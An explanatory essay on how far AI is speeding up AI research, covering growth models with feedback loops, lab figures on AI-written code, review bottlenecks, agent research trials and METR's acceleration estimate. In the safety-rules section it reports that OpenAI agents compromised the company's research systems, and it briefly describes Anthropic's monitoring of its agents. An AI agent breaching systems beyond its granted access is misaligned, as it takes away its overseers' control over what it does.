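Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, look at several research fields that help one another. For example, better chips speed up work on software, and better software helps people design chips. They also consider an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

Two feedback loops can sustain each other even if neither could keep going alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Progress in either field alone would slow down. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

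In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to a *singularity*, or infinite growth in finite time, within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Much of the gap between their forecast and Jones and Tonetti's therefore comes from different expectations about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

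The research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, once AI has automated the research, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements. The loops also run at very different speeds, since new software can spread in a day but a chip factory takes years to build.

In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research as well would speed this up, but automating research alone might not be enough.

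### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computation. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

The first number is the ratio λ/(1 − φ). It is taken to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and staff and computation appear to have grown at about the same rate. The third number, estimated from the historical relation between training computation and scores on the Epoch index, is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score.

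The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At 15%, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by about 1%, enough to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency.

The estimate of the current figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

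Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Coding is also only part of research, which is another reason to expect a lower total. However, 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, enough to meet the condition. The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. The table varies only that estimate.

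| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

All four rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At the highest rate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

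Their formula for AI labour allows a rough check of the engineers' estimates. If γ is at most 0.3, one point can add 15% to research effort only if at least half of all research spending goes on running AI researchers. Even adding 9% would require about 29% of spending. No laboratory has published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. So either the engineers overestimated their gains by a lot, or a better model is worth many more extra copies than the older studies suggest. In the second case, individual capability would matter more than it does in these models.

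Meeting the condition for a while wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose two programs each use half the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that program's computation to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect faster gains where results are easy to check, so AI might speed up its own research without becoming much better at other work.

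Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. If developers stopped adding computation, better algorithms would eventually stop making models more capable. Part of the measured progress in algorithms may come from better data, which AI systems can't always produce by themselves.

### What the models leave out

Any existing estimates of λ, the parameter that describes coordination, are based on human researchers. Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate it, and Cunningham and colleagues need only its ratio to 1 − φ. That ratio is enough when research effort grows at its usual rate, but not when a laboratory suddenly adds a million copies of an AI.

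λ could be much lower for AI than for people. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for teams that answer the same question, the effective size of a large team grows roughly as N^β, so β plays the same role as λ. At the values they found on arithmetic problems, using a hundred times as many copies would multiply the effective size by only about 1.07 if the copies debated and 3.2 if each reread its own answer. These figures are pessimistic for research, which splits into different tasks far better than a single arithmetic question does. Park and colleagues' agents also gained more from sharing results than from extra isolated copies, which suggests that λ depends on how developers organise the copies.

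Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could measure this by giving teams random amounts of research labour and computation, with AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

Institutions get much less attention in these models than computation does. In principle, replacing C with the capacity of regulators or managers would give the same kind of ceiling. But institutions also impose delays, which more spending may not shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of a Covid vaccine that waited almost a month after its trial results for a key meeting of the US drug regulator, which has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

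A delay of this kind would prevent the model with λ + φ = 1.1 from reaching infinity in finite time, because that requires doublings to become arbitrarily short. If each doubling of A had to wait a month for a training run or an approval, A could still grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If the wait were six months, A could grow at most fourfold, no matter how many copies worked on it or how clever they were.

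## Where AI's extra output is held up in laboratories and firms

The month-long waits in the last example were hypothetical, but AI laboratories and software firms have begun to show where real waits occur. Work starts as a draft, which somebody checks and corrects, and is finished when it improves a product or answers a research question. So far, AI has sped up drafting much more than the later steps.

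### Who writes the first draft

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's working programs by May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is measured in lines, so a long routine file counts for more than a short but difficult fix. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

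In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Level 0 means no AI involvement, and level 5 means that AI works without any person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None reached level 5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the result depends on how well those records show who did what. The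 tasks that Claude leads may also be less important than the rest, in which case they account for less than 26% of the progress.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as one that leads to a discovery.

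OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. The company says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the few-day tasks in its definition of an intern probably depend on people even more.

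These figures all come from the companies' own data, and both companies have reasons to look advanced. But both report that people still choose the goals. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning.

Agents have also replaced some of the help colleagues gave each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped offering them. This frees the experts for other work, but an Anthropic employee describes each question that goes to Claude as a lost chance to work with a colleague. If unwritten know-how spreads partly through this kind of help, staff may now pass on less of it.

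### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can check before it is merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

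| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that output rose 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Pull requests also got bigger, which makes it less likely that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

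The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Together with the shares in the table, this means roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The number with written human comments rose about 1.7 times, little more than the number of reviewers. So AI let the same people write far more code but hardly increased how much they could examine carefully.

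The company kept going by letting AI systems do much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, but AI reviewers may share blind spots with the AI systems that wrote the code.

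Elsewhere, developers often merge AI-assisted code without waiting for review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI in open-source projects received no outside review or comment, and that they were merged faster than others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the data by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those without signs of AI use.

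Supervising agents while they work takes human attention too. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring system flags around 100,000 records of their work each week for a closer automated check and passes about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, on to people.

### Knowing when an answer is good enough

Nobody can write a pass-or-fail test for a good answer to an open research question, as they can for a program. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the main questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors knew the subject well enough to judge the results in detail. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing time for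 experiments. It could also search the web, start helper agents and ask AI systems to review its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed their colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But Kirgis et al. rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and the agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up the ambitious ones when these quick tests failed, and drew negative conclusions that the evidence couldn't support.

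The agents may have had poor judgement, which is a limit on individual capability, or they may have lacked something that researchers learn from one another, such as how much data a convincing experiment needs. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, so they seem to have understood the subject reasonably well. AI reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, including the hand-picked examples. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to try a substantially different approach. This suggests that judgement was the larger problem, because they had already been told what was wrong.

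Missing knowledge could still explain part of the failure. The AI reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and researchers learn to tell these apart partly from colleagues and from their own rejected papers. One test would be to give the agents a short note from an expert on which criticisms matter most. If they then changed course instead of only adding caveats, they had lacked knowledge of the field; otherwise, the problem was how they used what they knew. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a tendency to cling to early ideas.

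Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI-written work. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar faults, although that agent did find realistic data. Models released since then may do better.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't carry over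 cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It asked models what they would do next at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had chosen a direction that proved to be a detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So models are getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but this test gives little sign that they can match researchers' best decisions.

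### From code to customers

A merged change has little value until it reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. At 180%, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have made the releases better, but the lack of extra downloads suggests users didn't value the improvements much or hadn't heard about them.

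McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, shows a similar gap in large businesses. Among firms with revenue above a billion dollars, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because competition may pass most of the gain to customers if all the firms in an industry become more productive. The survey question also can't show whether the firms that already benefited were benefiting more.

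Some projects need very little human checking. Automated tests and one supervisor were enough for the AI-assisted rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. A rewrite suits this approach because the old program shows what the new one should do. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The error rate showed whether the fixes worked. Designing a new product is different because part of the job is to find out what it should do.

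### Whether the laboratories are moving faster

For an AI laboratory, the finished result is a better model. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low.

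METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The main conclusion of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

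That may be compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison period included some AI help, so the speedup compared with no AI could be greater.

The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. It has also been rising as Anthropic trains new models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model, and 1.9 once METR added unreleased models. Outsiders can't check those unreleased results, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence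 METR had found most informative. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, where AI helps research most.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Respondents answered quickly and may have counted work they would never have done without AI. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options.

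Experiments with developers can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) required developers to do some tasks without AI and found that 30% to 50% of them had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore missing, so the measured benefit was probably too low.

Even accurate figures for individuals wouldn't show how fast the laboratory works as a whole. Suppose AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast, leaves the rest unchanged and doubles the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, AI then helps with about 55% of the original work, and the other 45% now takes 91% of the time. Making AI infinitely fast at the same tasks would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times. Extending the same 12-fold speedup to 75% of the work would raise it to 3.2 times. On these assumptions, a laboratory gains much more from AI that can judge results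 or review code than from AI that writes code even faster.

Researchers disagree about how much individual productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making each researcher's work about five times as fast would be enough. METR's result seems closer to Redwood's guess, since progress roughly doubled while even the employees' own estimates of their gains were well below the forty times that Anthropic's claim implies.

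### What a better model would fix

Several of the delays would shrink if models were more capable, even if nobody reorganised anything. An agent that rarely needed correcting would interrupt people less during long tasks. With better judgement, the agents in Kirgis's study would have dropped a failing approach while they still had time and money. More reliable AI reviewers could check more of the code that people no longer read.

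Firms still have to decide how far to trust those reviewers, and set rules for which changes can go in without human approval and who is responsible when one causes harm. A model that makes fewer mistakes would make those decisions easier, but firms would still have to collect the evidence and agree on an acceptable level of risk. Choosing between projects is also partly an organisational problem. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and cleverer models might well increase that excess.

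Safety rules can also hold up work, and a more capable model may need stricter rules. In July, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it limited work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power used to train models of that class fell by a further 59% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

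AI's output on old code may be limited both by its capability and by missing knowledge. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may be easier for AI to work with. A stronger model might be able to interpret the old code without help, but if nobody recorded why an odd-looking line is there, it may still need an explanation from someone who remembers.

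He and colleagues tried to find out whether the gains at that company came from better models or from practice, but the data can't separate the two. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing and had roughly doubled after nine months of use. That growth looks like people learning to work with a new tool, but three new Claude models also came out during the study, and usage rose steeply over the same months. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it had as large an apparent effect as the real ones. A trial could separate the effects of better models and experience by giving some experienced teams a new model while others kept the old one.

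### Temporary delays or lasting ones

Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks. The company in He's study moved much of its reviewing to AI within months and reached its target in the tenth month. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next year, though it changed its mind about them several times and isn't confident. If these cases are typical, the gap between drafts and results is a normal delay while people change how they work, and it should close.

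Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Kirgis's study, expect the delays to last much longer. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they rearranged the whole factory around small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. If they are right, the pressure on reviewers is an early sign of a permanent change in people's jobs.

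The history of computers offers evidence for both sides. As He and colleagues point out, firms' heavy investment in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where they also reorganised work and trained people. The benefits did eventually come. AI may spread faster, because it can help rewrite the software and instructions that a firm has to change. However, the company in the study had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper limit. Its spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold in nine months, which many firms couldn't afford.

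How long the delays last probably depends on who can change the procedure. A laboratory can let AI review its code next week if its managers accept the risk, but a hospital needs outside approval for a new treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about medicine and most of the economy, while AI research speeds up much sooner because it depends on a few companies with unusual control over their own work.
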